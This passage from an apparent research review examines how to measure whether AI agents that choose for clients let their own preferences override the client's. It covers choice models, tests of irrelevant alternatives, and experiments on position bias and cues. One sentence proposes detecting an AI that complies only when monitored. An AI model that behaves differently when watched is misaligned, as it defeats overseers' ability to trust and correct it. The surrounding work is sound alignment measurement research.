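The method can be checked, because every pair of options whose odds change must give the same α. The concert and the restaurant give −1/45 divided by −2/45, which is again 1/2. The museum and the restaurant can't be used, since adding the concert takes a third of the choices from both rules and leaves the odds even. The check also needs enough menus. With only the full menu and one pair, a researcher would have three free numbers from the AI to estimate three unknowns (α and two ratios of utilities), so most violations of IIA would fit the model, whatever had caused them.

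### Principals who always want the best option

Suleymanov assumes that the principal's choices vary and that every option has some chance of being picked. But a principal with an induced utility always picks the best option, so every other option has zero probability. The formula still works because its derivation only requires the principal's own instability to be zero, which is true when she always picks the best option.

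Suppose the museum is best for the client, and an AI with the same *v* of (1, 2, 3) complies nine times in ten. When choosing between the museum and the concert, it wrongly picks the concert 6.7 per cent of the time. When the restaurant is also available, it picks the concert 3.3 per cent of the time and the restaurant 5 per cent. Own instability is then 0.0300 and composite instability is 0.0333, which gives α = 0.9.

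Assigned utilities therefore make the pattern easier to see. Every choice of the concert or the restaurant is an error, and the ratio of concert errors to restaurant errors is 2 to 3, the same as the ratio of the AI's own utilities for them.

### When only the AI's choices are available

A company with records of an AI's purchases may not know what the customers would have chosen for themselves. Suleymanov calls this the field setting, and shows that with at least four options the AI's choices alone are almost always enough to recover α and both utilities, provided the choices violate IIA. But they aren't enough to tell which utility is the customer's and which is the AI's. An AI that follows the customer's utility three quarters of the time and its own one quarter of the time makes the same choices as an AI with the two utilities exchanged and the proportions reversed.

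In the paper's second example, the two sets of utilities are (1, 2, 4, 5) and (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5), with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The probabilities for the second option give a cubic equation whose solutions are the two true utilities, 2 and 4/5, and a spurious one of about 1.34. Each pair of solutions implies a value for the weight α. Repeating the calculation for the other options identifies the spurious solutions, because only the true pairs give the same weights, 3/4 and 1/4, for every option. The result shows how far apart the two sets of preferences are, but not which set is the client's.

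The need for four options matches an earlier result about rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies people who rank options by applying the Luce rule repeatedly, first to pick a favourite and then to pick from what is left. It proves that full rankings of four options can separate a mixture of two such rules, but full rankings of three can't always do so.

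Records from ordinary use often lack the variety of menus that this requires. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives an example in which one customer wants a quiet hotel and another wants to be near a meeting, but the same hotel is best for both, so their agents make identical bookings. Gupta also had GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano choose for simulated customers of four types, then tried to infer from logs of the choices which of two product changes the customers would value more. All 36 comparisons were inconclusive, even though Mini chose the best option 73 per cent of the time and Nano 56 per cent. A control program that always chose the best option did not resolve them either. The logs recorded the type of product and sometimes the context, but not the full menu, so the result doesn't count against Suleymanov's method. It suggests that a company would have to record the options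 its agents rejected.

Suleymanov proposes comparing α in the laboratory with α in the field to detect an AI that complies only when someone is monitoring it. If the principals are the same in both settings, the laboratory data would also show which utility belongs to the AI and which to the principal.

### Mistakes that come out as preferences

The Luce Alignment Model has no term for incompetence, so anything the AI does that the principal's rule doesn't explain, including errors, becomes part of *v*.

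The simplest kind of error does little harm. If an AI follows the client nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, the formula correctly gives α = 0.9. Random picking is a Luce rule with equal utilities, so *v* comes out constant, which gives a researcher no reason to infer that the AI favours anything. The AI could be either careless or indifferent between the options.

Suleymanov's procedure does much worse when the AI is merely less decisive than its client. Suppose the client's utilities are (9, 4, 1) and the AI chooses as if they were (3, 2, 1), the square roots. The AI ranks the options as the client does but picks the lesser ones more often. Its choices follow a single Luce rule, so they satisfy IIA, yet they differ from the client's. The procedure can then explain them only with α = 0, which means that the AI ignores the client completely and has tastes that happen to resemble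 hers.

Economists would usually interpret the same choices as noise. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the multinomial logit, the standard model of noisy choice, to estimate how language models weigh different errors in medical diagnosis. The logit is the Luce rule written with logarithms of the utilities. Taking square roots halves all the logarithms but leaves their ratios unchanged. Yamin and colleagues interpret only these ratios, because the logit can't distinguish smaller utilities from larger noise. By their method, the indecisive AI therefore has exactly the client's preferences.

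Neither interpretation follows from the choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't be split uniquely into preferences and a way of acting on them, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Researchers have to add assumptions that they can't get from observation. Suleymanov's main assumption is that the AI makes no mistakes in carrying out either set of preferences, beyond the variation the Luce rule allows.

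An AI can also make errors that violate IIA. Suppose that one time in twenty it misunderstands which option the client wants and picks one of the others at random. For a client who wants the museum, it picks the concert 5 per cent of the time when that is the only alternative, and 2.5 per cent when the restaurant is also available. The formula gives α = 0.95 and a *v* in which the museum is worth nothing and the other two options are equally good, so the AI seems to dislike museums. Giving the AI a client who prefers concerts would expose the mistake, because the AI would then seem to dislike concerts.

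*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) builds a different theory around misunderstandings. Its AI has a fixed ranking but may misinterpret the menu, and it picks its favourite from the options it perceives. In one example, the AI ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, but it mistakes *x* for *y*, *y* for *z*, and *z* for *x*. Given a choice between *x* and *y*, it takes the options to be *y* and *z* and picks *y*. A client with the same ranking would want *x*.

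In their general model, the AI's choices reveal only part of its ranking. If it picks *y* from a small menu and *x* from a larger one that contains everything in the small menu, it must prefer *x* to *y*, because the theory assumes that enlarging a menu never removes an option from the AI's interpretation of it. Without such a reversal, the ranking may stay unknown. A researcher can detect the mix-up in their example by offering one option at a time, since the AI would answer *y* when *x* was the only option.

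People also violate IIA when they treat similar options as one. Someone who takes a car half the time when the alternative is a red bus may, after a blue bus is added, still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of car against red bus then go from even to 2 to 1. Seshadri and Ugander also list the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it is in the middle of a range, and asymmetric dominance, in which an option is chosen more often when a clearly inferior version of it is present. An AI that had similar habits, or that responded to whichever option a menu made prominent, would violate IIA even if it had only one set of preferences.

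Suleymanov's conditions rule out some of these. In a mixture of Luce rules, adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one, so a strong asymmetric dominance effect would contradict the model. Weaker effects may pass, especially when the data are limited. In the first worked example, the odds of museum to concert change only from 7:8 to 1:1. A researcher needs about 2,250 answers from each of the two menus for that difference to be twice its standard error. Luce estimated that a test of IIA on two and three options would take thousands of choices. Seshadri and Ugander prove that testing for every possible violation requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options, although tests limited to small menus can need far fewer.

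### Checking the result against free choices

The most direct way to test whether *v* is a preference is to let the AI choose without a client. In the first worked example, *v* = (1, 2, 3) implies that the AI would pick the restaurant half the time, the concert a third of the time and the museum a sixth of the time. If it favoured the museum instead, *v* would not be its preference in any ordinary sense. The indecisive AI would also fail this test, unless it happened to share its client's tastes.

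A researcher can also use free choices to test the assumption that the AI's own preferences follow a Luce rule. The researcher would offer it the museum and the concert, then add the restaurant, without mentioning a client. If the odds between the first two changed, the AI would be violating IIA even though only its own preferences were involved, and the formula for α would not be valid.

Once the researcher knows the AI's own choice probabilities, it becomes much easier to estimate compliance. Take the museum and the restaurant, the pair that was useless before. The client picks the museum 3/4 of the time, the AI on its own picks it 1/4 of the time, and the AI choosing for the client picks it half the time. Solving

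1/2 = α × 3/4 + (1 − α) × 1/4

gives α = 1/2 from a single menu, without any violation of IIA. If the other two figures are already known precisely, a hundred delegated choices are enough to estimate α with a standard error of 0.1. The remaining menus can then test the model, since each should give the same answer.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, show one way to measure *v* separately. They offered 20 language models two tasks at a time and required each model to begin the one it chose. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is the Luce rule for pairs. They added a term for the tendency to pick whichever task came first or second, which was large in several models and would otherwise have distorted the utilities. They report the results as Elo scores, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in utility. The gap between a model's most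 and least preferred types of question was typically more than 600 points, a utility ratio of more than 30 to 1. A preference that strong should be easy to recognise in *v* if it affects delegated choices at all.

These results are less helpful for an experimenter who wants a second model as a control, because preferences over types of question were similar across models, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs. The correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks from different industries, so those tasks would be better for comparing models.

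### Mixtures and blends

Suleymanov assumes that each choice follows either the client's preferences or the AI's own. An AI might instead combine the two into a single compromise and follow that every time.

In the earlier budget example, a 10 per cent pull from the client's optimum of 80 towards the model's free choice of 65 gave 78.5. A blend would produce 78.5 every time, while a mixture would produce 80 nine times in ten and 65 otherwise. Both have the same mean, so a calculation based on averages, such as the pull target, cannot distinguish them. The researcher has to look at the individual allocations, which form two clusters under a mixture and one cluster, shifted away from the client's optimum, under a blend. The two clusters will be easy to see if random variation adds a standard deviation of 3, but with a standard deviation of 10 the smaller one would look like a slightly longer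 tail.

Research on perception shows why the averages can mislead. In *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation*, Laquitaine and Gardner studied how people judge the direction of moving objects. On average, people's estimates looked as if they had combined what they saw with what they expected. But the individual estimates had two peaks, and a model in which people switched between the two sources fitted them better. *Numerosity Perception in Peripheral Vision* simulates both possibilities for people judging numbers of dots. When the simulated observers take a weighted sum of two quantities, their repeated judgements form a single bell curve.

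When an AI chooses from a menu, Suleymanov's formula can't distinguish a blend of *u* and *v* from the AI's own utility. Any combination of the two is a single utility function, so if the AI chooses by the Luce rule, its choices will satisfy IIA. In the first worked example, an AI that averaged the two sets of utilities would choose according to (1, 4/3, 5/3). The formula would give α = 0 and so attribute those numbers to the AI's own preferences, although half the weight came from the client. Free choices would reveal the error, because without a client the AI would choose according to (1, 2, 3).

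The approach of Yamin and colleagues is better suited to blends. They use a model's diagnoses to estimate how heavily it weighs a missed illness relative to a false alarm, before and after telling it what weight to use, and compare both estimates with the assigned weight. For example, a model's initial diagnoses might imply that a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the assigned weight is ten and the later diagnoses imply eight, the model has moved three quarters of the way. In a separate prompt, they also ask the model to estimate the probability that the patient is ill. A model that underestimates this probability will miss more cases, and without the estimate it would seem to give missed cases too little weight.

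If the AI mixes objectives and its answers are independent, a user can counter leakage by asking several times and taking the most common answer, which will usually be the correct 80. Repetition doesn't help if the AI blends objectives, because every answer will be about 78.5.

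## Budget, lottery and portfolio experiments

Six experiments with budgets, portfolios, lotteries, simple games and medical diagnoses cover parts of the comparison between free and delegated choices. None of them has a model divide the same budgets twice, once freely and once for a principal with an assigned utility.

### What consistent choices show

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of the six studies, measured only free choices. It tested GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each task it had 100 points to divide between two goods, and the prices changed from task to task. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Each set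 had 25 tasks with the same pair of goods, and the researchers ran each set 100 times.

The researchers wanted to know whether a single utility function could explain all the choices in a set. Suppose the model has 100 points to spend, meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and it buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. When the prices swap, it buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. The two choices contradict each other, because each time the model turned down the other bundle even though it cost only 80 points. Economists score such contradictions by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Choices with no contradictions score 1, and these score 0.8 because the budgets would have to shrink by 20 per cent.

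GPT-3.5's average consistency score was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods, while people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves.

A high score is little evidence that a model would serve someone else well, because the choices can fit any utility function. If the Lisbon client's model ignored her and always spent 40 per cent of the budget on museums, it would score a perfect 1, although she wants 70 per cent. A model whose own preference shifted its choice to 62 per cent every time would also score 1. A model that aimed for 70 per cent but made arithmetic errors could score lower than either, even if its choices were better for her. Andrews (2026) makes the general point in *Revealed Rationality* that choices can be coherent whatever objective explains them. He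 proposes using such scores to evaluate and train models, but only alongside other measures.

Consistency also depended on how the question was posed. When Chen and colleagues gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, although the budgets were the same. When they offered 11 ready-made bundles instead of letting the model divide the budget freely, the scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores fell too, but by less. The team speculates that when a question is unfamiliar, the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". Andrews also cites work by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as biotechnology expert, made its budget choices much less consistent, and adding a client could have the same effect.

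GPT-3.5 would also have been a poor subject for a leakage test on these goods, because its own preference was too close to an even split. Its fitted utilities weighted the two goods almost equally in all four cases. At equal prices, they imply that it would spend 50.2 per cent of its points on meat, compared with about 63 per cent for the human subjects.

### Reading a preference from token scores

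In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster also measured only free choices, but for some models they could skip the sampling. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "A" and "B" have scores *u*_A and *u*_B, and the temperature is τ, the odds of writing A rather than B are

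exp( (*u*_A − *u*_B) / τ ).

The logit model of noisy choice has the same formula that a language model uses to turn token scores into probabilities, with utilities in place of scores. If the language model has to answer with one of two letters, the gap between their scores therefore shows how strongly it favours one option. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Evidence that the model has a preference has to come from how the gaps between scores change with the options on offer. The formula alone is not evidence, because it also applies when a model completes "The capital of France is", where the scores reflect knowledge.

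Buchanan and Foster used pairs of portfolios, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk, and they estimated β from how the score gaps responded to μ and σ. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and the other returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. Their utilities are 6 − 436β and 12 − 1,744β. The model should prefer the riskier portfolio if β is below 6/1,308, or about 0.0046.

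All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, so these two would choose differently in the example. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to estimate β from repeated answers. For the seven open-weight models, the formula explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the score gaps. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of option order by asking each question in both orders, but adding a clearly worse third portfolio still changed the odds between the first two.

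The estimates were less stable than the close fit suggests. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered β in two of the four models tested and raised it in the other two. An immediate one-letter answer may therefore be the wrong measure of free choice for an agent that reasons before it chooses for a client.

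### Installing a preference as a control

Buchanan and Foster also gave a model a risk attitude that they chose. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, training each further until its score gaps matched those implied by a target β. The targets were 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and 0.0045. On portfolios left out of the training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but their standard errors put the estimates about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets, although these differences are too small to matter in practice.

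An installed preference is known to the researcher, so it could serve as a *positive control*, a case with a known effect that a sound test should detect. If a leakage test missed that effect, its findings of no leakage elsewhere would not be trustworthy.

To run the control, a researcher could ask both copies to choose for a client whose β is 0.002. The cautious copy should sometimes choose the safer portfolio when the client would slightly prefer the riskier one, and the nearly neutral copy should sometimes make the opposite mistake. Fine-tuning might make both copies worse at following instructions or arithmetic, but that would not easily explain errors in opposite directions.

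An installed preference may not leak into choices made for the client. If both copies served the client perfectly, the test would correctly find nothing, and the researcher could not tell whether the test worked. It would be safer to install the leak as well, by training a copy to choose as if the client's β were shifted a tenth of the way towards the copy's own. Simulated choices with the same shift built in would be an easy way to check the statistics beforehand.

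Buchanan and Foster did not run this control. They tested the fine-tuned copies only on free choices, so their results do not show whether the installed attitude would affect choices for a client with a different attitude.

### Playing and advising

Two experiments measured choices a model made for itself and choices it made for someone else, but neither assigned the other party a utility. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a version of the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no reason to fear a refusal, and a player who cares only about money should offer nothing. They asked ten open-weight models to play as A, and also to advise A. Their regression estimates imply these average offers for seven of the models, with the game described in the third person both times:

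| Model | Offer when advising A | Offer when playing A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% |

Scout and Mistral Small 3.1 offered nearly half the pot when they played for themselves, but advised Player A to offer almost nothing. If Player A wants money, the models' own generosity hardly affected their advice. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised an even split. The prompt did not state Player A's preferences, so these two models may have followed their own preference for fairness or assumed that Player A was fair-minded.

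The models may also have misunderstood the rules. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40 per cent partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of about that size. This is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses, but not in this one. A model that confuses the two games will look more generous than it is.

Cook and colleagues ran a useful check in which B could take either share, so even a selfish A should offer half. The eight models they report on offered roughly half. But a model that splits everything evenly would pass this check without understanding the game.

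They also estimated how much the models disliked inequality. If A offers a share *p* of up to one half, the offer is worth

(1 − *p*) − *a*(1 − 2*p*)

to A, where *a* is the weight on being better off than B. Raising *p* by one percentage point costs A one point of money and reduces the inequality penalty by 2*a* points. A player with *a* above one half should therefore offer half the pot, and a player with *a* below one half should offer nothing. The estimate for Maverick was about 0.17, and the estimates for eight other models were between 1.5 and 3.7. Cook and colleagues compare these with an average of about 0.42 in experiments on people.

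Changing the size of the pot barely affected the offers. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange moved them towards self-interest, and so did directly altering the models' internal states. Telling a model to adopt a particular person's persona had less effect. Because the story around a decision can change the offer, the free choices and the delegated task should use the same story as well as the same format.

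In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play a game with two options. A player who picks "Hare" always gets 8. A player who picks "Stag" gets 9 if the other player also picks it, and 1 otherwise. The model picked Stag 61 per cent of the time when it played for itself, and 76 per cent when it also played for a teammate. In the human experiment they copied, people became more cautious when they were responsible for someone else.

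Paired copies usually settled on the same option and stayed with it, so the 15,000 choices in each condition are closer to 500 independent observations, one per session. Even on that count, the difference is about five standard errors. But it was sensitive to changes in the prompt. When DeAngelo and colleagues told the model it was a man, or that it was a woman, it took fewer risks for the pair than for itself. When they renamed the options A and B, it took the risk 1 per cent of the time for itself and 3 per cent for the pair.

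In most of these games the best choice depends on what the other copy will do, so it is hard to say which choices were mistakes. Mistakes are easier to identify in two further conditions, where a random program played the other side. If the program picks Stag with probability *q*, the average payoff from Stag is 1 + 8*q*. When *q* was one half, that average was 5, much less than the payoff from Hare. The model still picked Stag 36 per cent of the time for itself and 38 per cent for the pair, a difference that could easily be chance. When *q* was 7/8, both options had an average payoff of 8, and the model picked Stag 74 per cent of the time for itself and 88 per cent for the pair.

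The teammate therefore made a difference when taking the risk didn't lower the average payoff, but no clear difference when the risk lowered the payoff a lot. This pattern could come from a weak preference that matters only when two options are about equally good, or from the model reacting to a phrase about teammates in the prompt.

### Serving an objective someone has stated

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI agent chooses for real people, but did not measure what the model would choose for itself. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The people later chose from 13 new pairs themselves. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of these new choices when it had seen the person's earlier ones, 71 per cent when it had the written instructions,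 and 65 per cent when it had no information about the person.

People seem to have found it hard to put their tastes into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same person's earlier choices, the match rate was 73 per cent. Ellis and Huang think people's difficulty in describing their tastes, rather than any preferences of the AI's own, is the main source of misalignment in their setting.

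This design can't rule out leakage, because the researchers don't know the right answer for each person. A standard economic model fitted to the earlier choices matched 75 per cent of the new ones, about the same as the agent, so many of the mismatches may come from people choosing inconsistently. A researcher could check whether the informed agent, when it misses, tends to pick the same lottery as the uninformed agent. But with only two options, both agents will miss in the same direction whenever a person makes an unusual choice, even if there is no leakage.

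The agent also has to decide which evidence about the principal to trust. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the principal's instructions and earlier choices. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude chose the one implied by the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore make different errors for the same person.

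Assigned costs remove this uncertainty. The diagnosis experiment of Yamin and colleagues measured both sides of the comparison, since its four models saw the same patients with and without assigned costs. The patients might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions, and the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a model should diagnose the illness when

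*p* × (cost of a missed illness) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is the probability that the patient is ill. If a missed illness is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the model should diagnose it whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. A model that waits until its own estimate of *p* reaches 25 per cent is acting as if a missed illness were only three times as costly.

Assigning costs usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction, but often not by the right amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the assigned costs, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to move too little and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to move too far. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, but even the two versions of GPT-5 did so in 12.5 and 25 per cent of settings.

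Leakage would make a model fall short, since a model that mixes its own costs with the assigned ones will end up between the two. Mixing can't make a model overshoot or move the wrong way, so those errors need another explanation. Some may arise because Yamin and colleagues measure progress relative to the distance between the model's original costs and the assigned ones. If a model starts at a ratio of 2.2, is told to use 2 and ends at 2.4, its decisions have barely changed, but on their logarithmic scale it has moved about 90 per cent of that distance in the wrong direction.

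They also tested whether the models had failed to adopt the assigned costs or were choosing erratically. They calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it adopted the costs exactly, and this predicted fall had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual one. When they used the costs implied by the model's later decisions instead, the correlation rose to 0.91. The models therefore fell short mostly because they applied the wrong costs fairly consistently. This might be leakage, or the models might have been bad at turning stated costs into a threshold for diagnosis. An arithmetic control would help show which.

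The method doesn't perfectly separate beliefs from costs. When Yamin and colleagues gave the models the correct probability of illness, without mentioning costs, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. But the probability also made their decisions more consistent. High-reasoning GPT-5's decisions matched its fitted costs in 99 per cent of cases, up from 75 per cent without the probability. Stating both the probability and the costs would therefore make a better delegated task, because the model wouldn't have to estimate either.

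## Cues, option order and familiar formulas that imitate a preference

A feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options, can shift free and delegated choices in the same direction, and this shift can look like a preference. Such features affect an option's *salience*, which is how much it stands out because of its position, wording or familiarity, apart from its value to the principal. Using a familiar but wrong method of calculation can also look like a preference.

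### A bonus for coming first

Suppose a model is indifferent between a museum and a restaurant but favours whichever is listed first. Being first adds 1 to an option's token score, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7 at a temperature of 1. When the model chooses for a client, the option she wants gets an extra 3 points.

| | Museum listed first | Restaurant listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the museum when there is no client | 73% | 27% |
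| Wrongly picks the museum for a client who wants the restaurant | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrongly picks the restaurant for a client who wants the museum | 1.8% | 11.9% |

If a model favors whichever option comes first, a researcher who always lists the museum first will find that it seems to like museums and to let this affect its work for clients. Listing the restaurant first reverses both results. If a study used many pairs of goods and kept each pair in the same order when the model chose for itself and when it chose for a client, the model's free choices would predict its errors almost perfectly.

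Comparing two models may not reveal that an apparent preference is only a bias towards an option's position. If one model favours the first option and the other favours the last, each model's free choices will predict its own errors and not the other's, just as real preferences would. Cherep, Ma and colleagues found such differences in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), where 17 models chose between two products in a simulated online shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely.

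### Order matters most when the options are close

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster tested directly for position effects by offering twelve models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. Nine of the models chose one label more than 95 per cent of the time on average.

An appendix by Buchanan and Foster suggests that position can affect choices between different portfolios, although they write that it matters only when the portfolios are exactly the same and so has no economic consequence. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs chosen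 to be about equally good. Errors that cluster around near-ties could therefore come from position as easily as from a weak preference.

We can express a position effect as the expected return a client could lose because of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first added 0.17 to a portfolio's score, and each percentage point of expected return added about 0.039. Being first therefore raised the score as much as about 4.5 percentage points of return did. This rose to about 14 points when the model reasoned before answering. The first portfolio was always labelled A, so the letter may have contributed. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separates the effect of position from that of the label. It reports that, with up to 160 candidates, models' picks clustered near the start of the list even when the numbering ran backwards.

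Newer models show much less position bias on questions that have a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer between the four positions of a multiple-choice test. When models answered directly, without worked examples, moving the answer changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 3.6 points, compared with 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. DeepSeek's models showed almost no effect when they reasoned at length. Position effects can also be small when there is no right answer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most models choosing from randomly ordered lists of songs showed less position bias than people did. None of these studies tested the latest reasoning models on near-ties between goods, which a study of leakage would need to do.

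### Inferior options and sales messages

In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the models' odds of picking one of the original two over the other. Their scores suggest that the odds typically changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4, but by only about 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. If a researcher included the same inferior option in the free and delegated tasks, it could push the model towards the same good option in both.

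Across Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, the scores for sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the third option have a correlation of only about 0.24, though the researchers think the two are closely related. Correcting for order is therefore unlikely to solve both problems.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, on classification questions. Every added option changed the odds between the original two. Replacing the options' names with neutral ones, such as "Option 37", and moving the original wording into the descriptions did not reduce this effect, so it does not depend only on the names.

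Sales messages and product ratings can matter even more. Cherep and colleagues used ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them, to vary prices and add messages such as "This product is a best seller!" With ordinary product pairs, a message made GPT-4o 31 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 10 points for 30 human participants. When the products had the same rating and price, the effect on GPT-4o doubled to 62 points. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81 points more likely to choose a product. The effect on people was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

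These choices were not necessarily mistakes, because the user had not said what they wanted and a high rating is some evidence of quality. Once Cherep and colleagues described the user's priorities, the models followed them closely. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the user distrusted experts, and the other cues had little effect when the user's stated concern was price or ratings.

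A cue may therefore affect free choices strongly but delegated choices only slightly, especially when the client's utility is explicit. This makes a false finding of leakage less likely, but it also makes the free choices a poor guide to the model's preferences. The experiment does not show whether a stated priority also suppresses position effects.

How often a model chooses a product with a cue may not show how strong the cue is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, raised the price of the product carrying a cue until the model chose it only half the time. For each of six cues, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset the cue ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. In a study of leakage, the same method could show how much a client would have to lose before the model stopped following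 a cue.

### Irrelevant pictures and investment choices

A cue can affect a model's choice even when the model has assessed the facts correctly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The stock paid $10 three quarters of the time if it was good and one quarter of the time if it was bad. The models saw each payoff, so they could gradually learn which kind of stock they had.

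If the stock is good with probability *p*, it pays $10 with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so its expected payoff in dollars is 10*p* − 5. A model trying to maximise its payoff should choose the stock only if this exceeds $3, which requires *p* > 0.8.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and had it describe the memories the picture brought to mind. Zheng told the models that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment. Ten volunteers had rated how positive or negative each picture was, and Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating. Moving up one group made the model 1.68 percentage points more likely to choose the stock. Zheng reports this as 16.8 points over ten groups, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points.

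The models' probability estimates barely changed with the pictures. They averaged 49 per cent, and the correct probabilities averaged 50 per cent. The pictures did have a small effect when Zheng asked for the estimates immediately afterwards. A cheerful story shown before both a free choice and a delegated one could push both towards the riskier option.

The models also chose the stock much more often than their own estimates justified, whatever the picture. They still did so when Zheng removed the pictures, renamed the investments "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told the models to use only their stated probability. The models may have preferred risk, or they may have followed a simple rule, such as choosing the stock whenever it was more likely to be good than bad, which would put the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.8. Both the effect of the pictures and the gap between estimates and choices were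 smaller in the GPT-5 models.

### Mistakes with a direction

A model that uses the wrong formula will make systematic errors without any help from the prompt's layout. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, tested 27 language models on microeconomics problems. One problem was about a person spreading her spending over time. Her utility from spending *c* in a year was *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means that she is more averse to risk and to uneven spending. If she discounts next year's utility by a factor β and earns interest at rate *r*, her best plan is

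next year's spending = [β(1 + *r*)]^(1/γ) × this year's spending.

When choosing for someone who dislikes uneven spending, GPT-4o used a formula better suited to linear utility 42.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 11 per cent of the time. Linear utility does not account for that dislike.

Suppose a model leaves out the exponent 1/γ and so ignores the curvature. Two clients each have €100 and a γ of 2. The first earns 21 per cent interest and values both years equally. The second earns no interest and discounts next year's utility by a factor of 1/1.21. Both should spend €52.38 now. The faulty formula gives €50 for the first client and €54.75 for the second, so the model looks too patient with the first and too impatient with the second. A preference for saving would lower current spending for both.

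A study that used only clients like the first would miss this difference. It might also find that the model's errors match the choices it makes without a client, because the model may use the same familiar formula in both cases.

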